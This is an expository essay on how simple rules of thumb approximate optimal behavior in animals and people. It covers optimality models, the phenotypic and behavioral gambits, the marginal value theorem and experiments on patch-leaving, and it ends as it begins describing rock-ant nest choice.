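# How simple rules produce near-optimal behavior in animals and people

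## Optimality models and the mechanisms they leave open

Behavioral ecologists study how behavior helps animals survive and reproduce. They often calculate the best that an animal could do in some situation and then measure how close real animals come. Ants, birds and people often come close, in tasks as different as leaving a depleted food patch and catching a ball, but hardly anyone believes that an ant does the calculation. In many of the cases that researchers have examined closely, the animal follows a simple procedure that uses very little information and, under the conditions the animal normally meets, produces nearly the behavior calculated to be best. Biologists call such a procedure a rule of thumb, and psychologists call the same thing a heuristic. Both terms contrast with internal optimization, in which a process inside the organism represents several options and their consequences,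 compares them and selects the best. A chess player who thinks through three candidate moves and the replies to each is optimizing internally over those three moves.

### What an optimality model contains

An optimality model calculates the best behavior given a set of options, a currency and a set of constraints. The currency is the quantity the modeler assumes the animal maximizes, such as energy gained per minute. Constraints are limits on the animal, such as how fast it can walk, what it can perceive and its inability to feed in two places at once.

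*Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?* (Nonacs and Dill, 1993) describes experiments in which colonies of the ant *Lasius pallitarsis* could split their visits between two feeding patches, one with richer food where foragers risked death and a safe one with poorer food. Three currencies were plausible. A colony that maximized energy intake would always favor the rich patch, one that minimized deaths would always favor the safe patch, and one that maximized its own growth (new brood minus dead workers) would trade food against danger. The researchers separately measured how much brood colonies added per load of food at five dilutions, the weakest 16 times thinner than the strongest. Growth did not rise in proportion to food concentration, and colonies on the full-strength diet did not grow significantly faster than those on the half-strength diet.

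The difference in expected growth between the patches explained 82 percent of the variation in how the ants divided their visits, while the difference in calories was not a significant predictor. Colonies used the two patches equally when the better food roughly made up for the workers lost in getting it.

A model like this one yields a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. Here, the policy gives a share of visits for each combination of food and danger. The model does not specify the mechanism, the process inside the organism that produces the policy. The calculation does not require an ant to know how fast its colony is growing. Each forager might respond to the concentration of the food and to signs of danger in fixed ways shaped by natural selection, or foragers might compare the two patches from memory. Nonacs and Dill did not set out to distinguish these possibilities,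 and the model fits equally well in either case.

### One policy, several mechanisms

Different mechanisms can produce the same policy, so knowing an animal's policy does not always reveal its mechanism. *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) gives several examples. A copepod, a tiny planktonic crustacean, that swims in the light of two lamps follows a path as if each lamp pulled on it with a force proportional to the lamp's brightness divided by the square of its distance. The animal can follow this path without adding up any forces, just by turning to keep as much light as possible falling on its flat eye.

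Different procedures can also produce the same choices in human judgment. Suppose someone has to pick the better of two options from three yes-or-no cues, which deserve weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. One procedure adds up the weighted cues for each option and picks the higher total. Another, a heuristic called take-the-best, checks the cues in order of importance and decides by the first one that differs between the options. Because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights after it, the two procedures always make the same choice. To tell them apart, we need other evidence, such as how many cues the person looked up.

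Observing a policy rules out mechanisms that could not have produced it. In this field, "mechanism" usually means the procedure, not the tissue that carries it out. Many seeds sprout in spring warmth only after weeks of winter chilling, and some insects have a similar requirement before they emerge. A seed has no brain, so the physical machinery must differ, but Hutchinson and Gigerenzer point out that one algorithm might describe how both combine the cues of cold and warmth.

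### As-if claims and satisficing

Economists faced the question of mechanism before biologists did. In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman imagined an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knew the formulas for the best angles, judged the positions of the balls exactly, and calculated instantly. Nobody believes that he does, but Friedman argued that the prediction does not depend on believing it, because a player who could not somehow reach about the same result would not be an expert. He made a similar argument about leaves, which grow on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight its neighbors left available, and about firms, which competition drives out if they stray too far from maximizing their returns.

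This is an as-if claim, meaning that behavior matches what an optimizer would do, whether or not any optimizing happens internally. The claim is reasonable for billiards, but it doesn't predict where a player will fall short of optimal play, because that depends on how the player actually aims.

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, wanted a theory of how people actually make decisions. People have limited time, information and ability to calculate, which he called bounded rationality, and he proposed that they often satisfice, meaning that they look at options one after another and take the first that is good enough. A house seller does this by accepting the first offer above a price fixed in advance. Simon still found optimality calculations useful. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer note that he used one in the appendix to his 1956 paper to set the threshold, which the person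 then only has to apply.

In 1992 the ecologist David Ward proposed that satisficing could replace optimality in the study of foraging. Nonacs and Dill objected that nobody could ever refute it. If satisficing means doing enough to survive and reproduce, every living animal does it. If it means using a quick rule under time pressure, then the pressure is a constraint, and the quick rule may well be optimal for an animal with one second to decide. These objections seem right against satisficing as a rival account of what behavior is for, but they have much less force against satisficing as a mechanism, because a stated threshold rule makes predictions that can fail. Biologists have tested such rules in mate choice. A female who takes the first male above a fixed threshold should never go back to one she has passed over, while a female who inspects a fixed number and returns to the best should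 go back often. According to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, neither rule adequately explains the returns that observers typically see, or how the quality of earlier males affects whether a female accepts the present one.

### The phenotypic gambit

Behavioral ecologists leave out genetics as well as mechanism. Selection changes the frequencies of genes, so in principle, predicting which behavior will evolve requires knowing which genes influence it and how they combine. In 1984 the evolutionary biologist Alan Grafen named the usual way around this difficulty the phenotypic gambit. (A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behavior.) Researchers using the gambit reason as though the behavior were inherited in the simplest conceivable way. They assume that each strategy has its own variant, or allele, of a single gene, which offspring inherit unchanged from one parent. They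 also assume that a strategy's payoff is the number of offspring it leaves, and that mutation is frequent enough to give every strategy a chance to spread.

This assumption is plainly untrue of sexually reproducing animals, but biologists accept it for a practical reason. The philosopher Jonathan Birch observes in *Fitness maximization* that, for the vast majority of traits in the vast majority of species, biologists lack the genetic data they would need to do without it.

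Sickle-cell anemia is the standard case where the assumption that selection produces the optimal phenotype fails. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, and people with two copies have the disease. Where malaria is common, everyone would be best off with one copy, but two parents with one copy each will on average have one child in four with anemia and one in four without resistance. Selection therefore keeps the allele at a low frequency in these places, and the inferior phenotypes persist indefinitely.

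The way behaviors are inherited can also change which ones a model predicts will persist. In one game, pairs of animals contest a resource worth 1. Hawks fight for it, while doves give way to hawks and share with each other. When two hawks fight, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2, so each averages −1/2. A third type, the goose, takes the resource from a dove, gives way to a hawk and shares with another goose. If every type breeds true, as the phenotypic gambit assumes, the population settles at half hawks and half geese, each earning 1/4 per contest, and doves die out. But if hawks have two copies of one allele, doves two copies of another, and geese one of each, matings between geese keep producing doves. With random mating, the population settles at about 54.6 percent hawks, 38.6 percent geese and 6.8 percent doves. Geese then earn about 0.26 per contest, hawks 0.18 and doves 0.03.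 This inequality lasts because geese do not breed true.

Hammerstein (1996) acknowledged that recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can interfere strongly with selection on phenotypes. But he compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before reaching a final stop that depends mainly on selection among phenotypes. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no individual could do better by changing its strategy alone. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop, since a mutant allele that gave malaria resistance in one copy without causing anemia in two would spread. Birch accepts the argument but notes that it describes the final stop without showing that populations reach it, which depends on the mutation rate and on whether the environment stays stable for long enough.

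### The individual as maximizing agent

Biologists who use the gambit usually picture an animal choosing the available strategy that best serves its reproduction. Grafen has tried to show mathematically when this picture is legitimate, by starting from a model of changing gene frequencies and looking for a quantity that each individual, at equilibrium, behaves as if it were maximizing. His *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* covers the hard case of an environment that varies from one generation to the next. There the quantity is expected reproductive value, an individual's contribution to the gene pool of distant generations, measured relative to what everyone else leaves. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of the total, while 1,000 offspring in a population of a million are a thousandth.

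Write *f(s)* for the probability of environmental state *s*, and *r_P(s)* for the average number of offspring that strategy *P* leaves in that state. The expected reproductive value of an individual that plays *P* among residents who play *P\** is then

*Z(P, P\*) = Σ f(s) · r_P(s) / r_P\*(s)*,

summed over the states, and *P\** is an equilibrium when no alternative *P* brings *Z* above 1.

In Grafen's example, wet and dry generations are equally likely, and parents divide their effort between offspring that survive only in wet generations and offspring that survive only in dry ones. Suppose all residents put 80 percent of their effort into wet-weather offspring. A mutant that puts in 70 percent does 0.875 times as well as the residents in a wet generation (0.7/0.8) and 1.5 times as well in a dry one (0.3/0.2). The average is about 1.19, so the residents' strategy is not stable. If the residents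 split their effort evenly, every alternative averages exactly 1, and the even split is the equilibrium.

The proof assumes convexity, meaning that wherever mutation can produce two phenotypes, it can also produce every probabilistic mixture of them. Grafen calls this untrue but often reasonable to work with. His later, more general results assume no mutation, which seems to make things worse, since a population without mutation can never leave the sickle-cell trap. Birch explains that the theorems survive because Grafen defines equilibrium partly by phenotype, as a state with no expected change in gene frequencies and no phenotype that selection favors. The sickle-cell case therefore does not count as an equilibrium. A population made up entirely of people with one copy does count, though the next generation would disturb it at once. On Birch's reading, it remains open whether evolution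 tends to reach equilibria in this sense. Even a perfect result would support only an as-if claim. The analogy applies to organisms whatever their mental powers and does not imply that they reason.

### The behavioral gambit

Genes affect foraging decisions indirectly, by helping to build an animal that learns and decides. Its behavior on a given day depends on how well those abilities handle the situation. Optimality modelers usually leave this step out too, assuming that psychological mechanisms such as learning do not keep behavior from its optimum. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) named this assumption the behavioral gambit.

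Either gambit can fail without the other. Inheritance might be as simple as the phenotypic gambit requires, so that the best available learning rule takes over the population, but that rule could still produce poor behavior in some situations because the animal uses it in many others. An animal with very flexible behavior might also belong to a population stuck at a genetic equilibrium like that of the geese. Driscoll (2009), in *On our best behavior*, uses "phenotypic gambit" to cover both bets, that the psychology is straightforward and that the inheritance is, and urges researchers who study human behavior to give it up.

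How often the behavioral gambit works depends on how precise a prediction one wants. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer think it usually works well enough for behavioral ecologists, who are mostly satisfied if a model captures the rough shape of the behavior. Their example of what it misses is the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, which builds its nest by adding one hexagonal cell at a time. Up to the 15-cell stage, observers have found only 18 arrangements of cells. Minimizing building material would allow 155, and some of the 18 are not the most compact. A building rule predicts the nests far better. If the wasp puts each new cell where the combined age of the adjoining walls is greatest, it produces all but one of the observed arrangements, and a small error in applying the rule would explain the exception. Fawcett and colleagues conclude more generally that biologists should treat the mechanism,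 not the behavior it produces, as the target of selection.

### Criticisms of optimality models

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known complaint in 1979. They said biologists divided the organism into traits, invented a function for each, and replaced any story that failed with another, seldom considering that a trait might be a by-product of how the body is built. The usual reply is that an optimality model has to state its currency and constraints, which data can then contradict. In the ant experiments, for example, two of the three candidate currencies failed. But Nonacs and Dill concede that no experiment on one currency tests whether animals are optimal overall, an idea they treat as part of the definition of a perfectly adapted organism.

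Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, thought this concession undermined the whole approach. If modelers assume optimality and test only what the behavior is for, a poor fit shows only that they picked the wrong function. With enough freedom to choose the currency, the options and what the animal perceives, they can show that any behavior is optimal for something. Pierce and Ollason added that selection should maximize a forager's energy intake only if feeding is independent of everything else the animal does, which it is not when predators are nearby. They also rejected the comparison with design, because evolution keeps changing both the organism and the problem the organism supposedly solves.

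Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue of *Oikos*. They argued that the attack misread the logic of optimization, and that the charge of circularity mostly fails because "fitness" has a definite meaning within any particular model. They partly agreed with the complaints toward the end of the list, which concern how foraging research is done.

The objection about independence seems to lose much of its force when food and danger are measured in one unit, as they are with colony growth for the ants, but the complaint about rescuing models after the fact is harder to dismiss. Pierce and Ollason cite a 1977 study in which great tits stayed longer in each food patch than predicted by the marginal value theorem, a formula for the best moment to leave. Richard Cowie, who ran the study, got the model to fit by adding the difference in energy use between traveling and searching,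 which he did not measure experimentally. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer defend such amendments if the added hypothesis passes further independent tests. Nonacs and Dill come closer to meeting that standard, because they measured each diet's value in brood independently of the choices they wanted to explain.

### Ecological rationality and adaptation

Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies even more strongly to psychologists who study human heuristics, because nobody can observe the environments in which human minds evolved. Gigerenzer's research group in Berlin responded by making a smaller claim. A heuristic's ecological rationality is how well it performs, by a stated measure, in a stated environment. The same rule can be accurate where one cue matters far more than the rest and mediocre where all cues matter equally, while using little information in both. Calling a rule ecologically rational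 does not imply that selection shaped it for the task, as calling it an adaptation would, and the environment may be entirely hypothetical.

Showing that a trait provides a benefit doesn't show that it evolved for that benefit, though the two claims are easily confused. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer recall old illustrations of pink flamingos camouflaged against pink sunsets, in which the resemblance was real but the explanation was silly. Two of their colleagues built a model in which forgetting old information at a certain rate improves a heuristic that relies on recognizing one option and not the other. They did not conclude that human memory fades at its actual rate for that reason, because memory serves many other purposes. To support the claim that a heuristic is an adaptation, a researcher would have to show at least that people generally use it only in environments where it works well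 and beats the alternatives. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer admitted in 2005 that their own group's experiments had not yet shown this.

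## Deciding when to leave a depleting food patch

A tit searching a pine cone for larvae finds them more and more slowly as it empties the cone. At some point it would do better to fly to another cone, even though it eats nothing on the way. Ecologists call any local concentration of food a patch, and when to leave one has become a standard case for comparing an optimum with the rules that might approximate it. The ecologist Eric Charnov described the optimum in his marginal value theorem, published in 1976.

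### The marginal value theorem

Suppose that all patches are alike and that a forager spends *T* seconds traveling from each one to the next. If it stays *t* seconds in a patch, it gains *g(t)* units of food there. The currency is food per second over a long series of patches, travel included:

*R(t) = g(t) / (t + T)*.

A longer stay increases both the food and the time, so the best stay is the one at which *R* stops rising. Differentiating *R* gives a slope of

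*[g′(t)(t + T) − g(t)] / (t + T)²*,

where *g′(t)* is the rate at which food is coming in at time *t*. The slope is zero when

*g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T)*.

The left side is the forager's present rate of gain, and the right side is its average rate over the whole cycle of traveling and feeding. Staying another second raises the average while the present rate is above it and lowers the average once the present rate falls below it. This holds as long as returns diminish, meaning that food comes in more slowly the longer the forager stays.

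If patches differ in quality, the forager should leave each one when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment. It should therefore stay longer in rich patches than in poor ones and skip any patch where the initial rate is below that average.

For an example, let *g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/10))*. Each patch holds 10 units, and the forager gathers them at one unit per second to begin with and ever more slowly after that. Its rate at time *t* is *e^(−t/10)*, and Charnov's condition becomes

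*10e^(t/10) = t + T + 10*.

When travel takes 5 seconds, the best stay is about 8.6 seconds, and the forager leaves when its rate of gain falls to 0.42 units per second. When travel takes 20 seconds, the best stay is about 15.1 seconds, and the forager leaves at 0.22 units per second. Quadrupling the travel time lengthens the best stay by about 75 percent. Multiplying the food in every patch by the same factor does not change the best stay, because both sides of Charnov's condition are multiplied by that factor.

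To apply the theorem directly, a forager would have to know the gain curve and the best average rate.

### The flat optimum

Suppose the forager in the example learned to stay 8.6 seconds where travel took 5 seconds, and still stays that long where travel takes 20. It now leaves more than 6 seconds too early and gathers 5.8 units every 28.6 seconds, or 0.202 units per second. That is about 91 percent of the best possible rate, 0.222. Where travel takes 5 seconds, any stay between about 5.5 and 13 seconds yields at least 95 percent of the best rate for that travel time.

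This is a flat optimum, where sizable departures from the best behavior cause only small losses. The curve of *R* against *t* is level at its peak, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The curve is also lopsided. With 5 seconds of travel, leaving 3 seconds too early lowers the rate by 4.7 percent from its maximum, while leaving 3 seconds too late lowers it by 2.5 percent.

When the optimum is flat, leaving a patch somewhat early or late barely reduces an animal's food intake, so natural selection only weakly favors a more exact rule over a crude one. This also makes the rule hard to identify from intake alone, because an animal that gets 95 percent of the maximum may be following almost any sensible procedure. The length of its stays, and how they change with travel time and depletion, are more informative. How much a shortfall matters depends on the animal's needs. Getting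 9 percent less food might not matter in summer but might be fatal to a small bird in winter.

### Rules for leaving and the distribution of food

*Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four simple rules, none of which requires the forager to know how good a patch is when it arrives. Under a fixed-time rule, the forager leaves after a set time, whatever it has found. Under a fixed-number rule, it leaves after a set number of finds. Under a giving-up-time rule, it leaves when a set time has passed since its last find. Under an incremental rule, its tendency to stay declines with time and rises with each find. Because these increases add up, five quick finds will keep it in the patch much longer than one, while a forager using a giving-up time waits as long after the fifth find as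 after the first.

In 1981 Yoh Iwasa and colleagues showed that the best choice among such rules depends on how food varies from patch to patch, because that variation affects what a forager can infer from its finds. Suppose patches hold 10 items on average, and a forager has searched one long enough to have had a 50% chance of finding each item. The table gives the number of items it should expect to remain.

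| Items per patch | After 2 finds | After 5 finds | After 8 finds | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 in every patch | 8 | 5 | 2 | Fixed number |
| Random scatter (Poisson distribution) | 5 | 5 | 5 | Fixed time |
| Strong clumping (geometric distribution) | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | Giving-up time or incremental |

When every patch holds the same number of items, each find leaves one fewer, so the forager should count its finds to decide when to leave. When items are scattered independently of one another, its finds don't indicate how many remain, so only the time it has spent searching matters. When most patches are nearly empty and a few are very full, each find is evidence that the patch is one of the full ones, so the forager should extend its stay with each find.

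In 1984, Richard Green worked out a related case in which patches differ in quality and foragers search each patch without covering the same ground twice. The best such forager leaves when its total number of finds falls below a threshold that rises almost in a straight line with time.

A simplified version shows where the line comes from. Suppose the forager arrives with an expectation worth *a* finds in *b* seconds. After *n* real finds in *t* seconds, its estimate of the patch's rate is *(a + n)/(b + t)*. If it leaves when this estimate falls to the environment's average rate *R*, it leaves when *n* drops to *R(b + t) − a*, which is a straight line in *t*. (Green's threshold bends slightly because a forager on the line may still gain by waiting to see whether the patch improves.)

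The forager can apply this rule without doing the division, because the condition for leaving is the same as *a − Rb + n − Rt* falling to zero. That expression is a score that starts at *a − Rb*, loses *R* every second and gains 1 with every find. If *a* is 2, *b* is 4 and *R* is 0.25, the score starts at 1. A forager that finds nothing leaves after 4 seconds, and each find lets it stay another 4 seconds. An animal could follow this incremental rule with one internal quantity that falls steadily with time and jumps with each find, and its choices would match those of a forager that used probability theory to estimate the quality of each patch.

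Finding a host can make an animal stay longer in a patch or leave sooner. The parasitic wasp *Venturia canescens* lays its eggs in moth larvae that feed on stored grain and fruit, and it stays longer where the smell of larvae is stronger. In the 1970s Jeffrey Waage described an incremental mechanism in this species. The smell sets the wasp's initial tendency to stay, which declines with time and increases with each egg the wasp lays. In 1999 Driessen and Bernstein reported the opposite effect, with their wasps leaving sooner after laying an egg.

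Either response could be a good rule, depending on how much the wasp can learn from smell. A wasp that can learn little this way has to rely on its finds to recognize a rich patch, as in the bottom row of the table. One that can judge the number of larvae by smell is closer to the forager in the top row, for which each success leaves one fewer to find.

### Learning the average rate

The score in the incremental rule falls at the average rate of food intake in the environment, which is also the marginal value theorem's threshold for leaving. In a stable environment, natural selection could build a suitable value into the animal. In a changing environment, the animal has to learn the rate, which looks circular because the rate depends on how well the animal times its departures.

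In 1985 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston described a way for a forager to learn when to leave patches without knowing the best achievable average rate of gain in advance. The forager divides all the food it has gained by all the time it has spent, leaves each patch when its rate of gain there falls to this average, and updates the average as it goes. An average that is too low rises because the forager still gains food faster than that, and one that is too high falls because the forager gains food more slowly.

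The earlier example shows how fast this can work. With 20 seconds of travel, suppose a forager wrongly expects 0.6 units per second. It leaves each patch after 5.1 seconds and earns only 0.16. If it then adopts 0.16 as its standard, it stays 18.4 seconds and earns 0.219. With 0.219 as its standard, it stays 15.2 seconds and earns 0.222, which matches the best possible rate to three decimal places. A forager that averages over its whole history reaches the same rate more slowly, because its early mistakes stay in the total. It needs only two running totals and a sense of its present rate of gain, and never has to compare one length of stay with another.

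Some animals may leave a patch without deciding to. In area-restricted search, an animal turns often after it finds food and less often as time passes without any, so it stays longer where food is dense and moves away from where it is sparse. In *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, Haley and Chalasani (2024) review this behavior in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm one millimeter long with 302 neurons. When researchers move a worm off its food, it turns often and covers little ground, then explores more widely after about 15 minutes. When it finds food again, it goes back to turning often. In *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience*, Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025) note that area-restricted search can produce leaving times consistent with the marginal value theorem even when nobody defines the edges of a patch in advance. This is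 useful outside the laboratory, where food seldom comes in separate patches.

### Tests in people, gerbils and mice

Güldener and colleagues tested 52 people and 18 gerbils on tasks with the same reward structure. The people searched computer displays for targets that paid money and could switch to a new display whenever they liked. The gerbils poked their noses into two food spouts. In both tasks, the chance of a reward started at 100, 75 or 50 percent, with no signal of which, and then declined exponentially.

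People and gerbils both stayed longer in better patches and collected more rewards there. People spent about 46 seconds in the best patches and collected 11 rewards on average, compared with 33 seconds and 5 rewards in the worst. Gerbils spent about 21 seconds and collected 4 rewards in the best patches, compared with 14 seconds and 2 rewards in the worst. These results don't fit a rule of leaving every patch after a fixed time or after a fixed number of rewards.

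The incremental rule is harder to test. Stays with more finds were longer, but this would be so even if finds had no influence on the forager, because anyone who stays longer for any reason finds more. The researchers therefore simulated foragers whose stays did not depend on their finds and measured how much longer a stay became, on average, with each extra reward. In people, stays were 3.4 to 3.7 seconds longer per reward, clearly above the simulated 2.1. In gerbils, they were 3.4 to 4.5 seconds longer, below the simulated 5.5, so this comparison did not support the incremental rule. A separate analysis of the momentary chance of leaving did support the rule in gerbils, with each reward reducing that chance by 94 percent, but the estimate was very imprecise.

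The most detailed recent test is by Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*. They trained eight mice to run between two ports at opposite ends of a track. While a mouse kept its nose in a port, it could lick up drops of sugar water, which came at an exponentially declining rate. When it pulled its nose out, that port shut off and the other one offered rewards at the full initial rate. The track was 1 or 4 meters long, and the time constant of the decline was 3, 6, 12 or 24 seconds, with both fixed within each daily session. A larger constant means slower depletion, and the worked example above uses 10 seconds.

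The mice stayed longer when patches depleted slowly and when the track was long, as the theorem predicts, though track length had a smaller effect. The researchers compared how accurately three simple rules and two versions of the theorem predicted the length of individual stays. The simple rules were to leave after a fixed time, after a fixed number of rewards, or after a fixed time without a reward. The threshold for each rule was the mouse's own average across its sessions.

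One version of the theorem used the true depletion rate and the measured travel time. The other assumed that the mice followed the theorem but had mistaken beliefs about both. The researchers chose one believed depletion time constant for each real one, and one believed travel time for each track, to fit the observed stays as closely as possible while keeping the believed values close to the true ones.

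In later sessions with the same mice, the drops came much more irregularly, although the average decline was unchanged. For these sessions the researchers added Bayesian models. The modeled mouse enters each patch with beliefs about the initial reward rate and how fast it declines, uses the rules of probability to update them from the timing of the drops, and leaves when its estimate of the current rate falls to a threshold. The table gives each model's typical prediction error in seconds (the root-mean-square error, which penalizes large misses heavily). Stays averaged roughly 10 seconds.

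| Model | Fairly regular rewards | Irregular rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 4.88 | 4.92 |
| Fixed number of rewards | 6.57 | 7.03 |
| Fixed time since last reward | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| Marginal value theorem, true values | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| Marginal value theorem, fitted beliefs | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| Bayesian, fitted beliefs | – | 3.75 |
| Bayesian, fitted beliefs and thresholds | – | 3.54 |

The fixed-number rule failed badly. A mouse that waited for its sixth drop would stay longest where drops dry up fastest, and real mice did the reverse. Waiting a fixed time since the last drop could not account for the effect of track length, and it predicted stays that were too short in fast-depleting patches. The theorem with true values correctly predicted the direction of each effect, but it also predicted stays that were too short in those patches. Its overall error was almost the same as the fixed-time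 rule's, slightly larger when rewards were regular and slightly smaller when they were irregular. The comparison somewhat favors the fixed-time rule because that rule used each mouse's own average stay.

Only the version of the theorem with fitted beliefs did clearly better than the fixed-time rule, and it did so by assuming that mice underestimate how fast a patch runs down. When rewards were irregular, the first Bayesian model was not significantly better than this version of the theorem. The second Bayesian model, which also fitted a separate leaving threshold for each condition, was significantly better than all the models that used only average conditions or only recent rewards.

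Webb and colleagues conclude that mice forage by a hierarchical Bayesian strategy and that simple heuristics cannot explain their behavior. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because a comparison of models can only rank the models it includes. The study rejects three rules, each with a single threshold per mouse across all conditions. It did not test an incremental rule or a giving-up time that a mouse adjusts to the day's conditions. Omitting the incremental rule matters because the best Bayesian model worked in much the same way. That model used the drops in the current patch, and drops in earlier patches affected it only through the beliefs the mouse brought with it. Frequent drops raised its estimate and prolonged the stay, while gaps lowered the estimate. An incremental rule, with a score that fades over time and jumps at each reward, would behave similarly, and the data might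 not distinguish the two.

The study does show that mice are sensitive to the rewards in the patch they are in. They tended to stay longer than usual when drops happened to come in a pattern that made the patch look better than it was (the correlation was about 0.5). No fixed-time rule predicts that. In another version, mice with their heads held still ran on a wheel through a virtual track. Only three of the eight mice met the criteria for analysis. Those three stayed longer when depletion was slow, but the length of the track affected them only when rewards were irregular.

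### Leaving as a matter of chance

The marginal value theorem gives a single best moment to leave, yet the same animal in the same kind of patch leaves at very different times. In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) reanalyzed three earlier experiments to see whether chance in the decision itself could explain this. In two of them, 39 and 29 people played computer games, collecting milk or berries from patches whose yield declined exponentially. In the third, eight rats pressed a lever for a serving of sugar water that shrank by a constant amount with each press. The standard deviation of a subject's stays in one kind of patch was typically 20 to 50 percent of their average length, and it did not shrink with practice.

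In the researchers' model, the forager has some probability of leaving at every step:

*p(leave) = 1 / (1 + e^(c + Br))*,

where *r* is the current reward, *B* is the weight the forager gives to it and *c* is a constant bias. If *c* is −3 and *Br* is 5, the chance of leaving is 12 percent. If the reward then halves, the chance rises to 62 percent. The best-fitting version had one bias for each subject, nearly always toward leaving, and a larger *B* in poor environments than in rich ones. The same reward was therefore more likely to keep a forager in its patch when the surroundings were poor.

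Under the model, with exponential decline, the spread of stays should be about the same in rich and poor patches, even though the average stay differs. With the rats' linear decline, the spread should be greater in rich environments, where stays are shorter. The data showed both patterns. This is weaker support than a successful forecast would be, because the researchers had fitted the model to the same leaving times. Still, a single model fit both people and rats, whose patterns of variability would otherwise have suggested different decision processes.

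Scholey and colleagues also propose that each forager has an internal function that converts the average reward rate into the weight *B*. The evidence for this is weak because each subject experienced only two environments, and the general form of the function has two adjustable parameters, so it can match almost any pair of weights. The researchers acknowledge that they have not rigorously assessed its form.

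Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, also modeled the momentary chance of leaving, tracking each bird's head with six video cameras. Nine pigeons foraged on two platforms, each with 30 covered holes holding one pea apiece. Either both platforms were on the ground, both were raised 75 centimeters, or one was at each height. A pigeon was less likely to leave when it was pecking quickly or had traveled farther to reach the platform, and more likely to leave the more times it had already moved between platforms. When only one platform was raised, pigeons always went to the ground platform first, but over the whole session they were much slower to leave the raised one.

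These results fit the idea that costly travel prolongs stays, but as the authors say, the design breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. With only two patches and no refilling, a pigeon's earlier choices determine what the other patch is worth. Birds may also have preferred height because they felt safer there. Another finding is hard to interpret: birds that had pecked more on the current platform than on the other were less likely to leave. This seems odd if pecking uses up the food, but the researchers measured the ratio of pecks at the end of each visit, so long visits would have raised it anyway.

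### Why foragers stay too long

The most consistent departure from the theorem is overstaying. It appeared in all three experiments that Scholey and colleagues reanalyzed, in Webb's mice, and in the great tits whose long stays Richard Cowie attributed to the energy they spent traveling. But it is not universal. In the study by Güldener and colleagues, the half of the people with the longest giving-up times overstayed, while the gerbils left at about the right time or too early.

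Several explanations treat the long stays as sensible. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, attribute one to Alex Kacelnik, who pointed out that leaving too early is worse for a forager than leaving too late. Cash-Padgett and Hayden argue that animals that cannot time their departures exactly should aim to leave late, because this reduces the losses from their variability.

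In the worked example with 5 seconds of travel, suppose half of a forager's stays run 4 seconds over its average and half run 4 seconds under, a spread within the range that Scholey and colleagues found. The best average stay is then 9.9 seconds instead of 8.6. Variability can thus justify staying about 15 percent longer than the theorem's optimum, but not twice as long.

The benchmark may also be slightly off, because the theorem assumes that foraging goes on indefinitely, and experiments end. A forager with 10 seconds left has no reason to spend 5 of them traveling if its current patch still yields food at a reasonable rate. Simonelli and colleagues dropped the theorem for this reason when they designed a video game in which people had 25 or 50 seconds to collect coins. They calculated the best play from a tree of possible moves instead.

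Other explanations attribute the error to the forager's beliefs. It may still be learning about its environment, it may misjudge time or, as in Webb's fitted model, it may underestimate how fast patches run down. Not knowing the current gain is unlikely to fully explain why people stay too long. Players in the milk game did so even though they watched a bucket fill on the screen, with the level updated 20 times a second.

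A third group of explanations attributes overstaying to preferences. Foragers may prefer food now to food later, avoid the risk that the next patch will be worse, or be reluctant to leave a patch where they have already spent time. Scholey and colleagues add that a forager with perfect information could still overstay if it used the average reward rate in a way that gave too much weight to the reward in front of it.

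In the visual search task, people who stayed longer at each display earned less over the whole session, with correlations of about −0.7 in both laboratories. This suggests that overstaying was not only a sensible adjustment, which should have reduced earnings little or not at all. But the correlations may partly reflect differences in skill, since people who are slow to spot targets will take longer over each display and also earn less.

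Most of these explanations predict that people stay too long, so counting cases of overstaying will not settle the dispute. Scholey and colleagues suggest a more specific test of their own model. If people left closer to the best moment in some task, *B* should be lower, and the lengths of their stays should then vary more in poor environments than in rich ones, and more in high-yielding patches than in low-yielding ones. None of the three experiments they reanalyzed could test this prediction.

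## How ant and bee colonies choose a nest site

Unlike a tit deciding when to leave a pine cone, an ant colony or bee swarm has to agree on one new home, although each scout may have seen only one of the available sites. Ideally, the whole group ends up in the best site within reach before bad weather or predators do much harm. Rock ants and honeybees come close to this, and researchers have worked out much of what the individuals in both species do.

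### How a rock ant colony moves

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, called *Leptothorax albipennis* in older papers, lives in flat cracks in rocks, in colonies of up to a few hundred workers. Researchers house a colony in a cardboard-walled cavity between two microscope slides, then make it move by removing the top slide. Scouts then search the surroundings. A scout that finds a cavity walks around inside it, often leaving and returning before doing anything else. The cavity's dimensions, darkness and entrance width all affect whether the colony will accept it.

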